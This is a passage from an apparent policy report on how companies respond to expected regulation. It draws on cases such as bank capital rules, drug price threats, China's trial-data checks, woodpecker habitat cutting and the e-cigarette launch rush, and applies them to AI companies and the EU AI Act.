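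*Responding to Regulatory Uncertainty*, an early draft of the study by Hendricks, Shakespeare and colleagues (2015), concentrated on mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect homeowners' payments for a fee. The proposals restricted how much these rights could count towards a bank's capital. A bank could reduce its exposure to the rule in advance by reporting a lower value for the rights or by selling them, but a sale moves the risk to the buyer, who may face no such rule. Similarly, an AI company that expected a law covering public releases could use a risky model only internally.

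Firms can also lobby instead of investing in prevention. *Pollution Abatement Investment When Firms Lobby Against Environmental Regulation*, by Farzin and Zhao, models a firm that expects a higher pollution tax and can spend money either on cleaner equipment or on influencing the tax. The more the firm lobbies, the less it invests in cleaner equipment, and the effect is stronger when lobbying works well. A firm trying to delay the tax lobbies continuously and spends more over time, whereas one trying to lower the tax spends a lump sum on the date of the decision. So when a rule is expected, a company with influential friends in government may take less care than one without them.

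### What managers say they would do

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether expected rules make managers think harder about safety, which accounting data can't show. In their experiment, 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail each read a short text about AI in business. For a randomly chosen control group, the text mentioned concerns such as bias, safety and privacy but no regulation. The other four groups read about a law or an agency that could affect their use of AI. All the managers then said in how many business processes they would adopt AI the following year (3.4 on average) and how important they considered various ethical issues.

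| What the managers read about | Planned uses of AI | Importance of safety, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI law before Congress | −0.55 | +0.24 |
| Their own industry's regulator | −0.39 (could be chance) | +0.30 |
| Existing law, such as liability for negligence | −0.62 | +0.25 |
| California's new privacy law | −0.44 | +0.19 |

The general law reduced planned adoption by about 16 percent. Its effect on safety was moderate, at 0.25 standard deviations, which would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The control group had also read about safety, so mentioning the subject cannot by itself explain the difference.

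These answers match the two decisions in Shavell's model. Managers planned to do less of the risky activity, and they attached more importance to doing it safely. But the changes they made to their AI budgets would not obviously reduce accidents. Managers who read about the general law raised the share for developing strategy by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 15 percent. They cut the share for training employees to use AI by 2.3 points, although that estimate is less certain.

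The reminder about existing law announced nothing new, yet it reduced planned adoption at least as much as the bill did. Managers may have been reacting to the thought of legal trouble rather than revising what they expected governments to do. If so, the effect would fade once they returned to work.

Managers can also say in a survey that safety is very important without acting on it. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary for Brookings, acknowledges that they measured intentions, not behaviour. The fall in planned adoption came mainly from firms with less than $10 million in revenue, and the managers were buyers of AI rather than builders. A frontier company can't respond to an AI law by using less AI, because AI is its business. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI companies' customers than about the companies themselves.

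### Waiting for the rules

A firm can also hold back because it doesn't know what the rule will say. Holding back for this reason looks like caution but can make people less safe.

Suppose an AI company could spend $100 million on systems that protect its models from theft. The systems would reduce its expected losses by $20 million in the first year and $180 million after that. If the company knows that the systems will remain acceptable, it should build them now, for a net gain of $100 million. Waiting a year would lower the gain to $80 million.

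Now suppose there is an even chance that a law next year will require different systems, which would make these worthless. Building now gives an expected gain of 20 + 0.5 × 180 − 100 = $10 million. The company could instead wait and build only if the law accepts its design, which gives an expected gain of 0.5 × (180 − 100) = $40 million. So it waits, and its defences against thieves stay weaker for a year, even though everybody involved may want better ones.

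Liability that already applies can make building now better than waiting. If the company expected to lose $60 million from thefts in the first year instead of $20 million, building now would be worth $50 million and waiting would still be worth $40 million. The company has more reason to act if it could later be punished for being negligent today, and more reason to wait if it is unsure of the technical details of a future rule. Legislators can create both incentives at once by announcing that they will regulate something without saying how.

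Chang and colleagues found that American firms made less capital investment as they became more exposed to proposed rules. Almost all of the fall came from proposals on topics that the agency did not normally deal with, and familiar kinds of proposals had no clear effect on investment. Firms facing unusual proposals also held more cash. Uncertainty is a more likely cause than ordinary deterrence, because deterrence should also have reduced investment when a costly rule was familiar.

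The effect on risk depends on what the company postpones. If it orders fewer data centres and keeps more cash, its financial risk falls. If it holds back a new model, safety risk may fall for a while. But if it releases the model as planned and postpones the security systems, safety risk rises. Investment data cannot separate these cases, because a new factory and a new safety system count in the same way.

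### Do government checks replace a company's own?

Even a rule that arrives as expected could make companies less careful if they rely on the government to catch their mistakes. Suppose a company's tests catch 80 percent of dangerous flaws, and government testers independently catch half of the rest. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent. If the company then cuts its testing until it catches only 60 percent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent, as many as the company's original tests missed on their own.

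The company has some reason to cut back on testing. Before the government began testing, the company's better tests kept an extra 20 flaws in every hundred from reaching the public. Now they stop only an extra 10, because officials would have caught the other 10 anyway. However, if officials delay the launch each time they find a flaw, the company has a new reason to find flaws first.

A related problem arises between companies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, businesses that adapt a developer's model spend less on safety when the developer spends more, because they want a certain level of protection and pay only for what is missing. If they want 100 units of protection and the developer supplies 30, they add 70.

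| Protection the developer must supply | What the adapters add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |

A requirement that raises the developer's contribution from 30 to 60 gives the developer a larger share of the total but doesn't make the product safer. Only a requirement above 100 increases the total. More reassuringly, the total never falls. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* had found that weak rules could reduce safety, which the newer paper attributes to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

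The paper doesn't settle whether government checks make companies careless. It assumes perfect enforcement, so no company can gain by hiding a flaw from an inspector, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Its adapters, such as travel agencies with chatbots, want to avoid embarrassing errors and know how much protection the developer has supplied. A real company might overestimate what a government test had ruled out. That mistake could reduce total protection, particularly if officials tested for one danger, such as hacking, and the company took their approval to mean that the model was safe in general.

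### Signing the EU code a year early

The EU provides the clearest case of AI companies accepting duties before regulators could penalize violations. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines for another year. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

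Most of the conditions for deterrence were in place. The law had already passed, it plainly covered these companies, and it carried fines large enough to matter but small enough to pay. But signing also gave companies a recognised way to show compliance, while Meta would have to find its own. The Commission had also said it would be patient during the first year with signatories that had not yet put everything into practice. A company could sign for these reasons without planning to change how it built or tested anything.

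Under the safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should write down how they manage severe risks, assess a model before release, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Three of the companies that signed had already published safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. In May 2025, two months before the code appeared, Anthropic introduced stricter security and stronger filters against biological weapons for its new model, Claude Opus 4, under its own policy. The code cannot have required this change. Anthropic may have made it partly because it expected regulation, or it may have done the same anyway.

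Comparing the signatories with Meta doesn't help much, because the AI Act binds Meta even though it didn't sign the code, and Meta had published its own framework in February 2025. If Meta and the signatories behaved alike, the law could have influenced all of them or none.

The companies clearly produced documents and promises early, but it is much less clear that they delayed a release, dropped a feature or spent more on testing because of the code. The banks that faced Basel III also changed their reporting before they changed their business, so other changes could still follow even if the first year brought mostly paperwork.

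The paperwork itself may make later penalties more credible. A court deciding a negligence claim can compare the developer's conduct with a written standard that its main rivals accepted. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. And the AI Office can now check whether a company did the tests it described.

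## How drug makers act before new rules

Drug makers have dealt for decades with regulators who can check whether a company really did the tests it describes. In most countries, a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, and approval depends on clinical trials, which test the drug on people. Trials take years, so companies plan them early around what the regulator will want to see. Drug makers know from the start that they will need approval, whereas e-cigarette makers were already selling their products when American regulators began to require it.

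Price rules are much less certain than approval rules. American politicians have threatened to limit drug prices many times since the early 1990s, but few of these threats became law. Drug makers' behavior therefore shows how companies respond both to a rule they are sure of and to one that may never come. The two kinds of rules also affect different things: approval rules target safety risk, the danger to patients, while price limits reduce a company's future profits.

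### The price controls that never came

In January 1993 President Clinton put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force on health care reform. Leaks that spring suggested the plan would control drug prices. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) cites an estimate that drug company shares fell by more than 40 percent relative to the market in the year officials were drawing up the plan. The version the president presented in September had no general price controls, but Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over, would have bargained for discounts and could have refused to pay for new drugs it considered too expensive. Congress shelved the plan a year later.

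While the threat lasted, drug makers tried to look moderate. Merck had promised in 1990 not to raise prices faster than inflation, and eight other companies had made similar promises by March 1993. But each company lost money by holding its prices down, while all of them would benefit if restraint kept Congress from acting, so each had a reason to leave the restraint to the others. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a common limit on price increases, which antitrust law would normally forbid. The department refused on 1 October.

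Many companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram tracked the list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs in the US, counting each strength and package size separately. In the six months to October 1993, 162 of these prices changed, and 82 of them rose by almost exactly 4.2 percent. Price changes did not cluster this strongly in any other half-year between 1989 and 1996. General inflation was below 4.2 percent, but the association's president had mentioned that figure in a March speech as the previous year's rise in drug makers' prices.

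To test whether politics was the reason, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies by how much they stood to lose. Companies that earned more from drugs for elderly people were more exposed because the government could easily control those prices through Medicare. These companies were more likely to choose 4.2 percent in 1993, and they had shown no such moderation a year earlier, but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Companies with longer-lasting patents also had more to lose, but they were no more likely to choose 4.2 percent.

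The restraint may have been partly for show. When Ellison and Wolfram looked at what buyers of antibiotics actually paid, after discounts, they found much weaker signs of coordination. (The drug maker Eli Lilly helped to fund the research.)

The threat may have reduced research too. In *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation*, Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2009) measured how each company's share price moved around news of the Clinton plan and compared this with the gap between the company's later research spending and what they would have expected. Companies whose shares had fallen further cut research more, and the total reduction was about $1 billion, although the plan never became law.

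This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because a general industry slowdown would not have had its largest effect on the companies investors considered most exposed to the plan. But investors may have lowered their valuations of some companies partly for other reasons, such as a lack of promising new drugs, and those companies might have cut research anyway.

In the simple model described earlier, a coming rule that halves future profits makes a company take more risk, because it has less to protect. In 1993 drug makers instead gave up some revenue to protect their future profits, because they thought they could still prevent the rule. A company that considers a rule inevitable has no such reason to hold back.

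### Medicare begins to negotiate

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which cleared the Senate by one vote. The law made an exception to an earlier ban on the government negotiating drug prices, as *Negotiating Medicare Drug Prices* explains. Medicare can now negotiate the prices of certain brand-name drugs on which it spends more than $200 million a year.

The law delays lower prices longer for some drugs than for others. Small-molecule drugs, most of which are pills, are exempt for nine years after approval, according to *Revenue Differences Between Top-Selling Small-Molecule Drugs and Biologics in Medicare*. Biologics, which are made from living cells and usually injected, are exempt for 13 years. Officials can select a drug two years before the lower price applies, so some studies use seven and 11 years instead. Critics call the shorter wait for pills the "pill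 penalty". In April 2025 President Trump ordered health officials to propose changes to it, according to *Access Deferred Is Access Denied* (Perry, Barbieri and Fleisher, 2025).

The shorter wait matters most for trials that test an existing drug against another disease. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion to test a cancer drug on a second kind of cancer, and would win approval for that use seven years after the drug's first approval. The new use would earn $300 million a year until the negotiated price took effect and, for simplicity, nothing afterwards. The trial would lose money if the drug were a pill, which would earn $600 million over two years, but would be worth doing for a biologic, which would earn $1.8 billion over six years.

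Late approvals like this are common. Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act on small molecule vs biologic*, cite a finding that 46 percent of approvals for additional uses of recent small-molecule cancer drugs came seven or more years after the drug's first approval.

Researchers disagree about whether companies have dropped such trials. The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research group funded by drug companies, thinks they have. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) covers trials of approved drugs that began between July 2014 and June 2025. Companies started an average of 144 a month before the law and 92 a month after it, a fall of 37 percent. Among cancer drugs, trials of small-molecule drugs fell by 41 percent and trials of biologics by 36 percent. Using biologics as the comparison group, NPC estimates that the shorter wait reduced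 small-molecule cancer trials by 3.4 a month. An earlier version of the research estimated a loss of nearly five a month, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act*.

The 37 percent figure probably exaggerates the law's effect. Government-funded trials, which don't depend on future profits, also fell, by 28 percent. Subtracting that from the fall in company trials leaves only about 8 percentage points. NPC found that government trials had been declining slowly since before the law, but that trend explains only about three of the five monthly trials that disappeared.

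NPC also counted only drugs approved by March 2026. Its data therefore include a 2016 trial of a drug that was then in development and has since been approved, but omit a 2024 trial of a drug that will be approved in 2029. This makes recent years appear to have fewer trials than they did, regardless of the law's effect. The comparison between small-molecule drugs and biologics is less affected, but if a company moves a trial's budget from a pill to a biologic, the comparison counts the switch twice, as one trial lost and one gained.

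Kang, Liu and Ji found in a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article that overall activity across all clinical trials was stable. NPC objects that this average hides any change in the trials the law should affect first. It also points out that Kang and colleagues found fewer new trials at companies whose drugs were subject to negotiation.

Spending data are more reassuring. Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and Development Intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's Prescription Drug Provisions*, compared large drug companies that relied heavily on Medicare in 2019 with those that relied on it less. If the law had discouraged research, spending should have fallen more in the first group. Instead it rose more there, although the difference could be due to chance when they measured research as a share of revenue. The law may have helped these companies by capping what patients pay for drugs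 at $2,000 a year, so that more patients can afford their prescriptions.

This method can't detect a cut that every company made equally, because the law affected nearly all the companies in the sample. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supports lower drug prices, funded the work. The sample also leaves out start-ups, for which the evidence is mixed too. BioCentury's *IRA diverting early-stage investment from Medicare, small molecules* (2025) describes an industry-funded analysis that found investors had moved early-stage funding away from drugs for elderly people and towards biologics. But the economist Rena Conti told the Senate in 2024 that there was little evidence of a meaningful fall in total venture capital for new drugs, according to *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*.

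Most of these findings can be true at the same time. A company could drop late trials of its old pills, spend the money on new biologics and report the same research budget. Funders with a stake in the outcome may therefore not need to distort any results, since the choice of what to measure already makes a large difference to what a study finds.

The industry said different things to different audiences. Frank and Graham quote the drug makers' trade association, which warned in a lawsuit that the law would drastically slow innovation. But AstraZeneca's finance chief told investors that the effect would be "manageable", and the head of Sanofi saw no meaningful impact on the company's portfolio. Executives can face legal trouble for misleading investors, so the statements to investors are probably better evidence of what they expected.

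### Why less research does not mean more safety

Even if the law has reduced research as much as NPC believes, that would not show that patients are safer, because they can lose possible treatments without being protected from dangerous ones. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to reduce the number of new drugs in the US by about two between 2023 and 2032, about five in the next decade and about eight in the one after.

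Cancelled trials can make patients less safe. American doctors are allowed to prescribe an approved drug for diseases it isn't approved to treat. If the company cancels a trial for one of those diseases, doctors may keep prescribing the drug for it with less evidence about whether it works or what harm it does. The company's financial risk may fall for a while, because it keeps the $1 billion the trial would have cost.

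AI differs from drugs here because the research itself can endanger the public. If an expected rule led a company to cancel a training run for a more powerful hacking model, safety risk could fall. But as with capital investment, a fall in total research spending wouldn't show whether the company had cut the training run or its safety testing.

### China asks companies to check their own data

The best evidence on safety rules comes from China. On 22 July 2015 the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA) told companies with 1,622 pending drug applications to check their own trial data before inspectors did. A company that found problems could withdraw its application and reapply later. But if it did not withdraw and inspectors found fraud, the CFDA would refuse all its applications for three years, according to Chen, Chen and Chen (2021), in *The appearance and increase in the quantity and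 proportion of the clinical ...*.

At first most companies did not withdraw their applications. The *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from CFDI, the agency's inspection centre, records 317 withdrawals by 28 August. Inspectors began their visits in October. In November the agency published what inspectors would look for and rejected the first 11 drugs. Between 26 November and 20 January it announced another 805 withdrawals.

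By the end of June 2016, companies had withdrawn 1,193 of the 1,429 applications that needed trial data, or 83 percent, according to The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016). The China FDA had rejected only 30.

A company's choice depended on how likely it thought inspectors were to find a problem. Suppose a company with fraudulent data expects to earn $20 million if the regulator approves its drug now, or $10 million if it withdraws, repeats the trial and applies again. A three-year ban would cost it $100 million on its other drugs. If p is the chance that inspectors discover the fraud, keeping the application in is worth

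(1 − p) × 20 − p × 100 = 20 − 120p

If p is above one in twelve, this is less than 10, and the company should withdraw even though it would probably get away with the fraud.

Not all the withdrawn applications were fraudulent. The agency rejected some newspapers' reports that 80 percent of Chinese trial data were fake (Fassbender, 2016, *CFDA: reports of clinical trial data fraud 'not fact based'*). The agency said that some companies had broken the rules of good practice or had incomplete records, while others had untruthful data, some of it possibly deliberate. Honest companies may also have withdrawn because they feared inspectors would treat sloppy records as fraud.

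Inspectors found serious problems at some sites. CFDI describes a laboratory that supposedly finished its analysis in July 2010 on a machine that the factory did not certify until March 2011. Other trials had tested the company's drug against itself, so the results showed that the two samples were equivalent. Some researchers had failed to report serious harm to patients.

Chinese companies had needed approval before July 2015 too, and many had still submitted bad data, but now they expected someone to check it. In terms of the deterrence formula, the agency raised the chance of detection from a low level and attached a large penalty to being caught. It also let companies avoid the penalty by withdrawing their applications, an offer it later made more explicit. In a notice about another 14 applications, CFDA (2017) promised not to investigate companies that withdrew before an inspection.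 Such an amnesty gets bad applications withdrawn quickly, but if companies expect another one, they have less reason to submit honest data.

Companies also spent more on trials after the order. Chen and colleagues compared fees for lung cancer trials at three hospitals before and after it. For trials run by Chinese companies, the listed fees rose from about 26,300 to 48,900 yuan, apparently per patient. Most of the increase paid for coordinators, who handle records and other routine work. Chen and colleagues think this generally improved quality, but warn that some coordinators took over medical judgements that doctors should have made. The study had no comparison group and did not measure patient safety, so it is only modest evidence of greater care.

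### The cost of going first

Even an approval process that companies expect can encourage them to wait for someone else to go first. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that in the US, the first medical device in a new category spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process than later ones. A delay of this length accounts for at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found that the first company had an advantage instead.

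The delay seems to have come mostly from regulators not having settled what they wanted to see. It had little to do with how new the technology was. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that approval for later devices was about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, faster once regulators published guidelines.

If a device would earn $5 million a month, a 7.2-month delay would cost its maker $36 million. The maker should let a rival go first and learn from the rival's application, unless being first is worth more than that. Companies short of money can least afford the delay. Stern (2014), an earlier version of the research, found that such companies were 25 to 52 percent less common among the first entrants.

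Waiting could make later devices safer if their makers learn from the first one's faults. But it also leaves patients without a new treatment for longer, and the delay hurts careful pioneers as much as careless ones. Publishing the requirements early would remove much of the penalty for going first without lowering the standard. American officials, however, have kept secret their framework for testing AI models before release.

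Easier approval doesn't always make products more dangerous, either. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied cases in which the US relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. Companies then introduced more and better devices, and small companies responded most. The Cato Institute's summary of the research, which has the same title, concludes that deregulation can make devices safer. The institute generally favours deregulation, but its conclusion has a plausible explanation. American law protects makers of the most strictly approved devices from many lawsuits, so a company that no longer needs such approval may be more exposed to them.

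### What AI companies face instead

Expected approval rules worked in China because drug companies knew they needed permission, inspectors could check their records, and the regulator could keep a drug off the market. Only some of these conditions apply to frontier AI companies.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A hurdle that companies know about years ahead | Approval, based on clinical trials | Voluntary testing in the US; legal duties in the EU, but no approval before release |
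| Evidence that officials can inspect | Patient records, samples and machine logs | Test results and company documents; officials can also test the model themselves |
| A sale that officials can refuse | Yes, as a matter of routine | In the US, only by stretching other powers, such as export controls |

AI's advantage in the second row is that officials with access to a model can repeat a company's tests in days, while repeating a drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients. But the officials have no agreed standard for judging the results. A drug regulator can check whether patients did better than on a placebo, whereas nobody has settled how often a model can help an attacker before it is too dangerous to sell.

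Refusing a sale also achieves less if a company has published a model's files, because anyone may have a copy and no regulator can recall them all. A company that instead runs its model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

The larger difference is that a drug can do little harm to the public before companies sell it. American companies need permission before giving a new drug even to the first volunteers, and a trial endangers mainly the people who take part. An AI model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it. Thieves might steal it, employees might use it carelessly on important computer systems, or it might break into other organisations' computers during a test. A rule that applied only to sales would prevent none of this. It could even increase the danger if a company avoided the rule by keeping its most capable model for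 its own use.

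## Acting before the rule arrives

When companies expect a rule to exempt whatever already exists, they have a reason to act before it takes effect. The prospect of regulation can therefore speed up the activity that the regulation will restrict.

The reward for hurrying depends on how likely the rule is and how long the benefit lasts:

gain from hurrying = chance the rule comes × yearly saving from being exempt × years the exemption is useful − cost of hurrying

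Suppose an AI company sees a 60 percent chance that a law next year will require tests costing $50 million a year for each model, but will exempt models already on sale. If the company could sell its new model for four years, the exemption is worth 0.6 × 50 × 4 = $120 million. Launching in time to qualify would cost $80 million in overtime and mistakes, so the company hurries. If better models would make this one worthless after two years, the exemption is worth only $60 million and the company does not hurry. If the law also covers existing models, the company gains nothing by hurrying.

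The company must also be able to do the activity earlier. For example, it can launch sooner by cutting a month of testing, but it can't train a model on chips that haven't arrived. The formula leaves out harm to other people, so skipping safety tests to launch in time can still benefit the company.

### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers come

Some of the most careful evidence of an early rush comes from pine forests in North Carolina. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage an endangered species' habitat, but only where the animals live. The red-cockaded woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, the owner of land with a colony had to protect between 60 and 300 acres, and protecting 200 acres could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber. An owner without woodpeckers could cut freely, so owners with woodpeckers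 nearby had a reason to cut before the birds moved in.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did so. They used data on 1,199 forest plots surveyed in 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies around each one. The owner of a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting it between the two surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171, the average in the area where the birds were most common. These figures adjust for the value of the timber, the type of pine and whether a timber company owned the land. The difference was about 2 percentage points when they counted colonies within five miles instead.

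Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably changed their plans drastically while most didn't change theirs at all. Ben Cone, for example, had been letting his pines grow for 80 years before cutting them, but began cutting them at 40 years.

Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of habitat in the southern coastal plain. That is at most 1.6 percent of the region's suitable forest, but it might have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The law also stopped owners from cutting where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell which effect was larger. A rule may therefore do more good than harm even if it leads some people to act before it applies to them.

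Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did. But *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a later draft by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little sign of this rush in the 1990s. By then officials had moved to halve the area that owners had to protect for each colony. In 1995 they also began offering a deal called Safe Harbor, under which owners who looked after the birds already on their land would face no new restrictions if more arrived. These changes made the rule less costly and more predictable, which is a plausible reason for the decline.

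Landowners' fear of federal habitat rules could still return. In 2006 the town of Boiling Spring Lakes issued 368 permits to cut timber within a few months, largely because of that fear, according to *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

The woodpecker rule applied whenever the birds arrived, so owners had no start date to beat. A rush can be much faster when regulators announce a rule and then take time to enforce it. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report from 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year.

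### E-cigarettes and trucks

In May 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that from 8 August, e-cigarette makers would need its approval before selling a new device. Devices introduced before that date could stay on sale for up to three years while their makers applied and waited for a decision. Makers therefore had three months to introduce devices without prior approval.

As a result, e-cigarette makers launched many new products before the deadline, according to Fortune's *Why E-Cigarette Makers Just Launched a Flood of New Products* (2016). Staff at one company, Mistic, worked 14-hour days to finish a device in time. Many other companies met the deadline with prototypes or a few small shipments. The rules also covered cigars, and the president of one cigar company said the company had tried to do in 90 days what usually took three years.

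Sales also rose, with American convenience stores selling 22 percent more e-cigarette devices in the four weeks to 7 August than a year earlier (CStore Decisions, 2016). Ray Story, who ran an e-cigarette trade association, said companies that knew they would not comply with the rules had "dumped" their products on the market. The sales figures alone can't confirm this, because demand could have risen for other reasons. But if Story was right, the companies least likely to win approval had the most reason to rush. An AI licence that exempted existing models could have the same effect on developers who expected to fail its tests.

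Larger companies had less to fear from the rules. Reynolds, which made the best-selling e-cigarette, launched nothing new that summer, though its rival Altria added some flavours. Both could afford the approval process, and the rules were likely to drive some of their smaller competitors out of business.

The law also permanently exempted some products, but only those on the market before 15 February 2007. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Q&A on the FDA's New E-Cigarette Rules* explains that no e-cigarettes were on sale by then, so none could qualify. Many in the industry asked the FDA to move the date to August 2016, and the institute, which campaigns against regulation, supported them. Under the 2007 date, firms could not get a permanent exemption by launching products quickly, but the three years of extra sales were enough to cause a rush. The firms that rushed were later given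 even more time. *FDA's New Tobacco Strategy*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, describes how the FDA postponed the application deadline for products already on sale without reopening the market to new ones.

Customers can cause an early rush as well. American emission standards for heavy trucks usually apply only to new vehicles and tend to make them more expensive. A haulage company can avoid the extra cost by buying just before a standard takes effect. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that truck sales jumped shortly before new standards took effect and slumped afterwards.

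The number of purchases the standards moved is less certain. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reports that industry analysts put it at around 55,000 trucks before the 2007 standard. The dealers' association NADA cites a survey by the consultancy NERA that found 104,077 extra sales in 2005 and 2006 and a shortfall of 149,272 in the next two years. The shortfall is about 45,000 larger than the surplus, so moved purchases can't explain all of it. The recession that began at the end of 2007 probably explains much of the rest.

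The statistical evidence from Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins makes some early buying likely, but it does not support any particular industry figure. Environmental groups doubt that such rushes happen. Three of them commissioned a study from the consultancy ERM (2022), which found no evidence of early buying, according to a sceptical article in Heavy Duty Trucking. Both the groups and the dealers had a stake in the answer, because the government was about to set another standard and dealers could use the prospect of a rush to argue against it.

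The truck rush also raised financial risk. Dealers stocked up on the older models in 2006, and NADA blames the swings in demand for capital shortages and some business failures. An AI company that bought chips early to avoid an expected restriction could face a similar problem, because it would have to pay for them even if demand fell.

### Do fossil fuel producers hurry too?

Climate economists call their version of the early rush the "green paradox". An oil producer can sell a barrel now or leave it in the ground for later. If the producer expects climate laws to reduce demand in 20 years, waiting becomes less attractive. When many producers sell sooner, the price falls and people burn more oil today. A law meant to cut emissions could therefore raise them before it takes effect.

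*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. People could bet on whether it would pass, so the daily odds showed how likely they thought it was. When the odds rose, the price of oil futures (contracts to deliver oil at a later date) fell. Prices fell most for the latest delivery dates, which makes sense because the bill would have restricted fuel use for decades.

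From these price changes, Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised the world's current oil consumption by 2 to 4 percent. They found similar price falls after two court rulings that pointed to limits on fossil fuels, and in months when the media paid more attention to climate policy. The prices are good evidence that traders expected an early rush. But Norman and Schlenker inferred the extra consumption from prices rather than observing producers pump more oil.

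The paradox did not fully appear in the American coal market. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied a 1990 law that limited sulphur pollution from American power plants starting in 1995. Owners of high-sulphur coal had the most reason to sell before the limits began. Coal prices did fall, and power plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but the study found no evidence that they used more of the high-sulphur kind. It concludes that market conditions and other regulations prevented the paradox. Firms may therefore have an incentive to act before a rule takes effect but little room to do so because of buyers, contracts or existing rules.

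### What the AI Act spares

The EU's AI Act treats products differently depending on when they reached the market. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the full wording before and after the July 2026 amendment.

| Product | On the market before | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
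| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |

The exemption in the first two rows may never end, though the Act's outright bans still apply. According to the amendment's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Some e-cigarette makers similarly met their deadline with a token shipment.

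The 2026 delay gave companies more time to qualify for this exemption. Under the old text, a high-risk system had to be on the market before 2 August 2026, whether it was stand-alone or part of a product. Makers of stand-alone systems now have 16 more months. Makers of AI in products have 24 more, even though the delay postponed their duties by only 12. The amendment therefore removed the reason to hurry in the summer of 2026 but created a new one for 2027 and 2028, when many more systems will be ready to sell.

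Critics predicted this. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who warned that launching early would be most advantageous for the riskiest systems because the most requirements would otherwise apply to them. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software that could remain exempt from it indefinitely.

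The exemption is less valuable because the company must keep the design unchanged, particularly in a field that moves as fast as AI. Suppose complying would cost a maker of hiring software €3 million at the start and €500,000 a year afterwards. Over four years the exemption saves €5 million. But if the company loses €1.5 million in sales each year because it can't make major improvements, it loses €6 million, more than the exemption saves. A company whose customers rarely want changes, perhaps because it sells a simple scoring tool, has much more to gain. The value also depends on what regulators and courts will count as a significant change.

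Frontier AI companies benefit less from the Act's exemptions. General-purpose models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, but anything the companies release now must comply from the start. By August 2027, a model from early 2025 will have little commercial value.

### Has any AI company hurried?

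There is no direct public evidence that an AI company has sped up a release or a training run to get ahead of a rule. The critics Soares quotes describe an incentive, but none names a company that has acted on it. It may be too early for such evidence, since the deadline for stand-alone systems is still a year away.

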